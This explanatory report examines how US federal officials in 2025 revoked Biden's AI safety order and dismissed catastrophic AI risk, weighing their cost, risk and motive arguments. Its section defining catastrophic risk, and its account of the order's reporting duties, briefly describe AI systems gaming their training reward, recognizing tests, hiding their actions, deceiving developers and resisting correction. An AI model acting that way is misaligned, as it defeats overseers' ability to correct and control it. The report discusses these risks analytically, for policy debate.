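# How US federal officials dismissed catastrophic AI risk in 2025

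## The officials, the risk and the word "doomer"

Under Joe Biden, US federal officials treated the most capable AI models as a possible source of very large harm and required their developers to report the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order behind that policy on the first day of his second presidency, in 2025. Over the rest of the year, his vice president and technology advisers told the public that fears of an AI catastrophe were overblown, that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China, and that some of the people raising the alarm did so for money or market position. But by the spring of 2026, the White House was discussing government review of powerful models before their release, according to *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer.

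### The officials

JD Vance, a former venture capitalist and senator from Ohio, became vice president on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later he spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies. The trip was his first abroad as vice president, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* (2025). He was the most senior official to argue publicly against a focus on AI safety.

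David Sacks did much more of the arguing. Trump chose him in December 2024 as the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency (formally, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto). Sacks is a venture capitalist, a former PayPal executive and a host of the *All-In* podcast, which he continued while at the White House. He was a special government employee, a status for outsiders who serve for a limited number of days and may keep some private business. His investments became an issue in December 2025. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by NPR's Bobby Allyn, said that Sacks and his company still held stakes in more than 400 technology firms with ties to AI. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings at a loss to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. By the spring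 of 2026 he had left the post for a seat on the president's council of science advisers.

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He was previously a managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, according to *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025.

Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the senior policy adviser on AI. Trump picked him in late 2024, and the choice angered some of the president's supporters because Krishnan favored skilled immigration (Brady, 2026, *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*). He helped shape the administration's main AI strategy and planned to leave at the end of June 2026 to start an outside policy institution (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*).

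Howard Lutnick, previously head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, became secretary of commerce in February 2025. His department contains the small federal office that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2025, Lutnick renamed the office from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, had the shortest stay, working at OSTP as a senior adviser from April to August 2025. He was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July, but his name is not on it. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, credits the plan to Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser.

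### The events of 2025

- 20 January: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.
- 23 January: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and gives his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.
- 11 February: Vance speaks in Paris.
- June: Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute.
- 23 July: the White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- August: Sacks posts that predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which AI speeds up its own improvement within days to months, have failed.
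- October: Sacks accuses the AI company Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it.
- 11 December: Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record. His order of 23 January, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already refers to Order 14110 as "revoked" and adds an instruction to find and undo whatever federal agencies had done under it. Accounts often treat the two orders as one. The White House's own fact sheet of 23 January, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), credits that day's order with the revocation.

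A list like this leans toward what the White House published about itself. Hendrix and Lennett (2026) collected a year of such documents in *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* and warned that it leaves out the work of departments and agencies. They also quoted the scholar Alondra Nelson, who regards the administration's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", carried out through trade restrictions, industrial policy and limits on the states. So "deregulation" fairly describes what happened to federal safety rules in 2025, but not AI policy as a whole.

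### What catastrophic AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Harms such as deepfakes, biased hiring software and lost jobs can ruin lives, but they fall far below that scale.

The risk has two main forms. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do great harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking infrastructure. Someone with a harmful aim lacks some of the skill to carry it out, and the model supplies that skill, perhaps by explaining why a laboratory procedure keeps failing or by finding a software flaw that lets an attacker in. Researchers can study this fairly directly by giving one group a model and another only the internet, then comparing how far each gets.

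Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot be corrected or stopped. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Developers train models by rewarding behavior that scores well, and a model may learn to pursue whatever earned the score, which can differ from what the developers wanted. In a weak system, this is a minor problem that developers can fix. But a system that can make long plans, recognize when people are testing it and hide what it is doing might prevent the fix. The evidence for this risk is more indirect than for misuse. Researchers can look for deception or resistance to shutdown in staged situations, but they must then argue about whether a more capable model would behave the same way outside the test. This is probably one reason many people who accept misuse risk remain doubtful about loss of control.

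The two forms can overlap, as when a criminal deliberately releases a system that nobody can then recall, but they call for different precautions. Screening synthetic DNA companies' customers would help stop a would-be bioterrorist but do very little about a model that deceives its developers.

The word "chance" in the definition also matters. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent expects AI to go well, but may still want expensive precautions, as an engineer would for a reactor with a 5 percent chance of meltdown. So an official who says that AI will probably go well is not disagreeing with that person.

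### Risk claims, cost claims and motive claims

Officials in 2025 tended to run several arguments together, sometimes within a sentence, and the arguments need different kinds of evidence.

A risk claim is a statement about how likely or how severe a harm is. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio made one in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), writing that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Sacks made another, in the opposite direction, in his August post about takeoff. Model tests, incident records and the outcomes of earlier predictions can support or undermine such claims.

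A cost claim is a statement about the money, speed or national advantage lost because of a safety rule. Vance made a typical one in Paris when he said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The relevant evidence is economic, such as compliance bills, delayed products and firms that move elsewhere. A cost claim can be correct however large the danger is. To show that a rule is not worth having, an official has to weigh these losses against the harm the rule might prevent, which requires a risk claim.

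In the same speech, Vance made a claim about motive, which concerns why someone warns of a risk rather than whether the warning is true. He told the audience that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, they should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a reasonable question, and people might be able to answer it from funding records or a company's lobbying. But a firm can profit from a true warning. Motive matters most when people have only the speaker's word, as when a company describes a model that no outsider has examined, and it matters little once others can check the warning.

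The same rule should apply to the officials. Kathleen Clark, an ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were a "sham" that allowed him to profit from his position. If she is right, that is a good reason to check what he said about AI, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

Lutnick's statement on renaming the AI Safety Institute combined two kinds of claim. Platformer quoted him complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", which is a claim about motives, and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators, which is a claim about the burden of regulation. Neither remark addresses how dangerous the models were that the institute was set up to test.

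### Who counts as a doomer

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s it described people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a young man who has given up on the future. People who worried about AI used "p(doom)" as half-joking shorthand for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made their worries widely known, supporters of faster AI development began calling the other side "doomers". The label sorts people into two camps and hides the differences in their p(doom) estimates.

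Here "doomer" means someone who thinks AI may well cause catastrophe. The word is mostly pejorative, and officials also used it for people who hold weaker views. Journalists have broadened it too. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, defined the doomer mindset as the view that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity and might even cause societal collapse. That wording is Bove's, not Sacks's, and "net negative" is a broad criterion. The article also reported a survey, which Sacks had cited at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in which only 39 percent of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83 percent of people in China. Some of the other 61 percent of Americans were no doubt undecided, but Bove's definition could still include a large part of the country.

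Eliezer Yudkowsky is a doomer by any definition, including the narrower one, because he expects human extinction if developers build superhuman AI with anything like present methods. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

Dario Amodei is harder to classify. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI models, and in 2025 he put the chance that things go very badly at about one in four. Bove reported that in November of that year he said on the television program *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves, and asked for "responsible and thoughtful regulation". His beliefs alone fit the definition of a doomer, but he also expects enormous benefits and is racing to build the technology, which the word does not usually suggest. Critics can easily claim that he has a business motive for his warnings,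 but that claim seems odd because few companies advertise by calling their own product a possible catastrophe.

By the end of 2025 states had passed more than 100 AI laws, and NPR reported that most of them dealt with deepfakes or required developers to disclose more about how their models work. A legislator can vote for such a law out of concern for consumers, without being a doomer or having any opinion on extinction. Yet at Davos Sacks spoke of state laws, left-wing senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data center construction and a national "fit of pessimism" as parts of one problem. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had asked for limits on data centers in the same month, and a person's view about where to put data centers is weak evidence of their p(doom).

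Fear of losing work to AI does not make a person a doomer either, since unemployment, even on a very large scale, is not mass death or loss of human control. The administration took this fear more seriously than its rhetoric might suggest. Vance told the Paris audience that AI would "never replace human beings", but five months later the Action Plan recommended rapid retraining for workers displaced by AI. Sacks signed the plan, so he would come close to counting as a doomer if worry about jobs were enough.

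Elon Musk has warned of AI catastrophe for more than a decade and has spoken of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models, and the same year he founded his own AI company, xAI. His beliefs meet the definition of a doomer, but like Amodei he builds the technology he warns about. Unlike Amodei, he was also part of the administration. From January to May 2025 he was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, and he and Sacks had been colleagues at PayPal. The dispute over catastrophic risk divided Trump's own coalition as well as the parties. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wanted AI laboratories to stop pursuing superintelligence until people understood the risks better, and he lobbied against Sacks's policies at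 Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida estate.

Administration advisers, above all Sacks, used the word "doomer" in posts and interviews, but it does not appear in the main statements of the administration's position: Vance's Paris speech, Executive Order 14179, the fact sheet released with the order, and the AI Action Plan. Sacks, who wrote online of a "doomer industrial complex", also signed the Action Plan with Kratsios and Rubio, so the choice of words depended on the setting as much as the person. The official language could still be sharp, and both the fact sheet and the plan describe Biden's AI policy as "dangerous".

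## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the argument from cost

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which Trump's staff called dangerous. It is 36 pages long and covers subjects ranging from visas for AI researchers to housing discrimination, mostly by instructing federal agencies. AGORA's policy database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. It affected the developers of the largest models mainly through one short passage, section 4.2.

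### What the largest developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order concerned "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these to include large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order listed three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The first two are misuse risks and the third is loss of control, so the order treated both forms of catastrophic risk as possible, though it gave no probability for either.

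Nobody can tell from a model's design whether it will be good at such things, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of the time, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 25,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

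A company planning such a run had to tell the government about the training, how it was protecting the run from intruders, and who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Until federal guidance on testing was ready, these were the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

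Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get a license or approval before training or releasing a model. A company could report that its model was alarmingly good at virology and release it the next day without violating the section.

The order's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Many Republicans thought this a misuse of the act. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired a hearing on the order in March 2024, asked what test results had to do with defense production. According to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives, she called the rules illegal, as the attorneys general of 20 states had also argued, and complained that powers meant for an emergency would have no natural end. At the same hearing, Chilson (2024) accused the government of overreach in *Government Overreach in the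 Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the act for shortages and production crises involving physical goods.

Commerce answered that the act expressly allows the president to demand reports for studies of the industrial base, and defines national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Biden had also invoked the act's milder information-gathering powers, which Lawfare, a legal affairs site, distinguished from its core powers to compel production. Lawfare judged that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably relying on the core powers when he threatened Anthropic in 2026. So the Trump administration did not keep to a narrow reading of the act when it wanted something from an AI company. The legal objection to Biden's order may still be right,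 but it does not depend on what the reports cost to write.

### What was in force by January 2025

Commerce began collecting information under the order on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. Three days later the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share vital information, especially safety test results. The duty to report was therefore in force, though Commerce had collected the information through a survey rather than a permanent system.

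In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in a draft rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the bureau to say whether it planned a training run or cluster above the threshold in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

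Another proposal, also still a draft, would have required cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers rented their machines to train the most powerful models.

Much of the order's other work was already complete, because it consisted of reports, guidance and research programs due in 2024. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that finished items would probably stay in place unless agencies acted to replace them. The revocation halted the unfinished rules and the requirement to submit safety test results. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* listed the reporting requirement first among the changes likely to matter to private companies.

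### How onerous were the reports?

Trump's fact sheet described the order as "onerous and unnecessary government control" and gave no figures. About four months earlier, the Commerce Department had estimated in a draft rule that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the new survey would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

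Five thousand hours a year is the working time of two and a half full-time employees for the entire industry. Split equally among 15 companies, it would be about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. If only five companies qualified, each would need half an employee. At $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of a single training run at the threshold. Commerce also believed that all or virtually all models in use in 2024 fell below the threshold, so most developers had no burden at all.

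The estimate may be too low. An agency that wants a rule has an incentive to understate the burden, and the hours spent filling in a survey leave out other burdens, such as lawyers' reviews and the risk that secrets might leak from a government computer despite the rule's promise of confidential treatment. Commerce also expected the number of companies to grow as AI advanced, although it could raise the threshold in response. But even if the estimate was too low by a factor of ten, the industry would need 25 people to do the paperwork, at companies that employ thousands.

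Supporters of the revocation could reply that they objected to government "control", the word the fact sheet used, rather than to the paperwork. A government that receives regular reports on unreleased models is well placed to start asking for changes to those models. On this view, the 5,000 hours were only the start. The worry is reasonable, since governments tend to add to reporting systems, but it is a prediction about later rules, and the White House could have kept the reports and refused the additions. "Onerous" is hard to defend as a description of what companies had to do in January 2025.

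### The revocation of 20 January

Before any of these costs were known, Trump had decided to revoke the order. He promised to do so at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, some weeks after Biden signed it and before Commerce had surveyed anyone. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him pledging to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens".

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or Executive Order 14148. It revokes 78 of Biden's actions, and the AI order is 59th on the list, between one on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank.

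The list has a short preamble, which says Biden embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government and criticizes diversity programs, open borders and climate policy. The order mentions AI only in the title of Executive Order 14110, which it revokes. It therefore ended the main federal policy on AI safety without giving any reason related to AI.

New presidents often cancel a predecessor's orders in bulk, and a list of 78 items leaves little room for argument, so its absence is not especially sinister. Trump also left some of Biden's AI policy alone. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* that the list did not include an order on AI infrastructure from the last weeks of Biden's term.

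Others gave the missing reason, including Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency who held no post in the administration. He celebrated the end of an order that "the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place", The Washington Times (2025) reported. ("Decels" are people who want to decelerate AI.)

### The reasons given on 23 January

Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, does discuss AI. It makes its case in five sentences, and the rest is definitions, instructions and legal boilerplate.

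In Executive Order 14179, the White House credited America's place at the forefront of AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. It claimed that, to keep this lead, the country must develop systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It did not explain how bias would make the United States lose its lead, and the connection is not obvious. Chinese developers have to train their models to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, yet they have still built very good ones.

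According to the remaining sentences, the right government policies can secure America's leadership, the order removes policies that act as barriers to innovation, and the United States aims for "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not identify a barrier or how much innovation it had prevented.

Trump's order directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the policy of dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, and grant exemptions in the meantime if they could not do so immediately. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. An adviser who wanted to keep a measure against biological weapons could have cited "national security", which is part of the stated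 policy. But the order did not require reviewers to consider whether a measure reduced a danger.

The fact sheet released the same day is blunter, calling Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and claiming that they "would stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". Elsewhere the White House wrote that the order had already hampered innovation. That stronger claim would need evidence of something delayed or abandoned, and the fact sheet offers none. It repeats the points about bias and dominance, then praises Trump's first term, including what it calls the world's first regulatory guidance for private AI development, so the White House evidently did not think all government guidance was harmful.

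Much of the fact sheet's language predates the administration. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The January 2025 fact sheet keeps most of that sentence but replaces "Radical Leftwing ideas" with "onerous and unnecessary government control", which shifts the objection from the order's politics to its burden. Both documents also support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing.

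The complaint about politics had some basis. Biden's order made "equity and civil rights" one of its eight principles, and its definition of red-teaming mentioned "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws testers might look for. A conservative could fairly suspect that safety testing would become a way to adjust a model's opinions. But the tests that companies specifically had to report concerned weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication. Of these, only influence was close to the dispute over speech. The White House could have removed the equity provisions and kept the reports on biological weapons.

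Neither the order nor the fact sheet says whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone could have agreed with every sentence of the order whether they put the chance at 20 percent or at zero. The closest thing to a claim about risk is the word "unnecessary" in the fact sheet. The White House did not say whether it meant that the danger is very small, that the safety requirements do nothing to reduce it, or that something else already deals with it.

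### The order against state laws

By the end of 2025 no federal reporting rule remained, and the administration turned its objections to the states. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and contains the administration's clearest official statement of the argument from cost. According to the order, the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and to win, its companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

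The order makes three complaints about state laws. Fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. Some laws introduce ideological bias, and the order's example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that it says "may even force AI models to produce false results". Some states also regulate business beyond their own borders.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. It also directed the commerce secretary to publish a list of onerous state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a law for Congress that would override state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure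 and the states' own use of AI. The order does not list catastrophic risk as an exception, though it leaves room for others. AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists the task force among the actions that followed.

The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. It quoted Trump as saying that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Bove quoted Sacks at Davos in January 2026 as worrying that "we could lose the AI race" if there were "1,200 different AI laws in the states". Sacks also called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury". But most bills never become law, and the states had passed roughly a tenth of that number. Although Sacks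 said "if", a listener could easily have thought that 1,200 laws were on the way.

The patchwork complaint is nevertheless the best version of the argument from cost. A company that wants to sell one product nationwide may have to study dozens of laws, and a start-up has fewer lawyers than Google. Reasonable people who care about safety can prefer one good federal rule to many uneven state ones. The difficulty is that Trump had removed the beginnings of a federal rule in January and had not replaced it by December. (Biden's order would not have overridden the states either, so keeping it would not by itself have prevented the patchwork.)

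The December order also tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, which suggests that reporting was not the administration's main objection to Biden's policy. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, called Biden's order burdensome but listed transparency and child safety among the protections that a federal framework should respect. It distinguished these from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

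### The argument from cost

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety rules slow down American AI companies.
2. If American companies slow down, the United States will lose the AI race to China.
3. Losing the race would be worse than the risk that the rules reduce.
4. So the United States should not have the rules.

Officials usually stated the first two claims and left the audience to infer the third. The third matters most here because, without it, the argument shows only that safety has drawbacks.

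The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If AI becomes decisive for military power, a government that falls behind may be unable to recover. American restraint would not remove the danger either, since a Chinese laboratory could build the same system a few months later, perhaps with worse precautions and certainly without American regulators. Someone very worried about catastrophe might therefore want the United States to stay ahead. Some people at American AI companies sincerely believe this safety argument for racing China.

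Some rules would surely slow American companies. A law that made developers wait a year for approval of each model would hold them back a great deal, and fifty conflicting laws could be nearly as bad. But the effect depends on the rule, and the argument is weakest for the reporting requirement that Trump revoked. Reporting that takes two months of one employee's time does not delay a training run that uses 25,000 chips. American companies led the field throughout 2024, while the requirement was in force.

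The December order credits deregulation with "trillions of dollars of investments". But investment in AI was already rising very quickly under Biden, and companies had many reasons to spend more in 2025 that were unrelated to the reporting survey. The figure cannot show how much the revocation contributed, because we don't know how much companies would have invested if Trump had kept Biden's order.

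The US lead over China in AI is small enough that losing it by slowing companies down is a serious concern. Bove described Chinese research as rapidly closing the gap, with models from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek matching or beating Western ones on some reasoning tasks. DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. If the lead is a matter of months, a rule that delays US companies by six months could eliminate it.

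But China regulates AI too. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering a chatbot to the public. The assessment is mostly about political content, so it isn't a model for safety policy, but it is a bigger obstacle to release than anything in section 4.2. DeepSeek caught up despite these requirements. The December fact sheet calls for sparing American companies restrictions "that their international competitors do not face", but it overlooks the ones China imposes.

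Speed also depends on things other than regulation, above all on chips, and the administration's chip policy conflicts with its argument. Limits on chip exports were the main American effort to slow China down. Freifeld (2026) described Biden's last export rule as the end of a four-year campaign to hobble Chinese access to chips.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped that export rule. The Trump administration had blocked Nvidia in April from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, but Trump allowed sales to resume in the summer. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Three days later he signed the order against state laws, arguing that the country was in a race it had to win.

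The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so a Chinese laboratory with 25,000 H200s could train a model at Biden's reporting threshold in about four months. It is hard to see how a few hundred hours of paperwork per company could threaten American leadership if selling H200s to China did not.

Sacks and Lutnick answered that Chinese developers who use American chips and software come to depend on them, while a ban gives the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which can spend the revenue on catching up. That may be correct, though people who follow the chip industry closely disagree about it. But selling chips to China helps the United States win the race only if winning means that the world runs on American technology. Losing would then mean a smaller market share, which would be bad for Nvidia and the American economy but could not justify accepting a higher chance of mass death. The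 argument from cost works only if winning means being the first to build systems that decide wars. Losing that race might be grave enough to justify the risk, but selling China the chips would then look reckless.

In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft of a new chip export rule. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration about how to reach dominance while protecting national security. Commerce had just promised that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who had seen the draft said it also looked quite burdensome.

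**Is losing worse than the risk?** This takes a comparison that none of the documents attempts. Let *a* be the amount by which a rule lowers the chance of catastrophe and *C* the harm a catastrophe would do. Let *b* be the amount by which the rule raises the chance of losing to China, *L* the harm of losing, and *K* the rule's ordinary costs in money and time. The rule is worth having if

*a* × *C* > *b* × *L* + *K*.

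The administration argues that *L* is very large, but that is not enough, because *L* counts only in proportion to *b*. A rule that barely slows anyone barely raises the chance of losing, so even a very large *L* adds little to the case against it. Suppose the reporting rule raised the chance of losing the race by one in a thousand and lowered the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. Since the rule's other drawbacks are small, the choice would depend on which outcome is worse. Most people would probably say catastrophe, unless losing the race was likely to lead to something equally terrible.

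Officials could have argued instead that the reports did no good, so that *a* was close to zero. There is a decent case for this, since Section 4.2 did not allow Commerce to stop a release and the government could have received an alarming test result without acting on it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had called the information vital for making sure that models were safe, reliable and hard to misuse. In its draft rule in the Federal Register, the bureau explained that the reports would help the government judge which models were dependable and secure enough for defense work, and whether it needed to counteract dangerous capabilities or ensure better safeguards. A government cannot respond to a danger it does not know about, and a company's own tests are often the first sign of one. A public debate about whether the reports did any good would have been useful, but the White House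 did not start one because it had described the reports only as a burden.

Being ahead of China also does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A system that its developer cannot correct or stop is dangerous even if the developer is American, and a lead of a few months may make it more likely that the accident happens in America. A lead does little to prevent misuse either, since a terrorist could use whichever country's model is ahead. It does help if the leader is willing to use some of it to take precautions. The January 2025 order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance" dominance, and neither it nor the December order specifies how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down.

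By mid-2026 the White House had accepted some of the burdens it had objected to. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary and focuses on hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which is much more control than Biden's reporting rule would have given the government.

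## Vance's Paris speech and the rejection of international AI safety work

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vance made the administration's case at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India hosted in February 2025. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had started in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a meeting largely about catastrophic risk. South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024.

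The focus of the Paris meeting had begun to shift away from safety before Vance arrived. NPR's report, Shivaram (2025), described the meeting as "becoming less and less about safety". Deseret News listed the themes as public interest, work, global competition, ethics and international standards, and mentioned safety only under ethics. It reported that the audience was mostly supporters of AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, with a few critics such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about them.

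### What Vance said

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. Near the start, according to Roll Call's transcript, he said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but "to talk about AI opportunity". He said that people usually respond to a new technology by being "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite.

He then made four points. The United States would keep its AI technology "the gold standard, worldwide" and become the partner that other countries choose. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. American AI would stay free from ideological bias and would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path".

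Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers "really miss the point". The context suggests that he meant people at work, not humanity as a whole. His only support was the assertion that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI, from law to manufacturing, supplement workers. Even if that was true in early 2025, it could not justify "never", especially when several leading companies were openly trying to build systems that could do most of the work people do.

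In the speech's most famous line, from a passage about electricity, Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He added that power plants and chip factories would win it. Few people would disagree with the line taken literally, since hand-wringing means worrying without acting. Much of the safety work then under way was practical, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and Vance did not say whether he thought this work was useful.

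Vance did think that AI could be dangerous. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, spy on people, censor speech and spread propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned countries against buying cheap, subsidized technology from such governments, such as security cameras and 5G equipment. He did not discuss engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI.

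Vance ended by recalling that, the day before, his hosts had let him hold the saber of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison with AI fits misuse fairly well, although a stolen AI model, unlike a sword, can be copied many times. It does not fit loss of control at all, because a sword has no goals and does only what its holder makes it do.

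Vance then conceded that his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". He did not say which safety concerns should remain.

### The case for opportunity over safety

Vance argued, roughly, that AI could bring an industrial revolution as important as the one that followed the steam engine, but that societies can lose such a revolution by being too cautious, which they tend to be. He concluded that governments should focus on the opportunity.

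To show the size of the opportunity, Vance listed fields that AI might transform and gave an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. Spending forecasts show only what investors hope for, but his claim that the opportunity is large is plausible, and many of the people most worried about catastrophe would accept it. They worry partly because they expect AI to be so powerful, since a technology that can transform medicine can probably also help someone make a disease.

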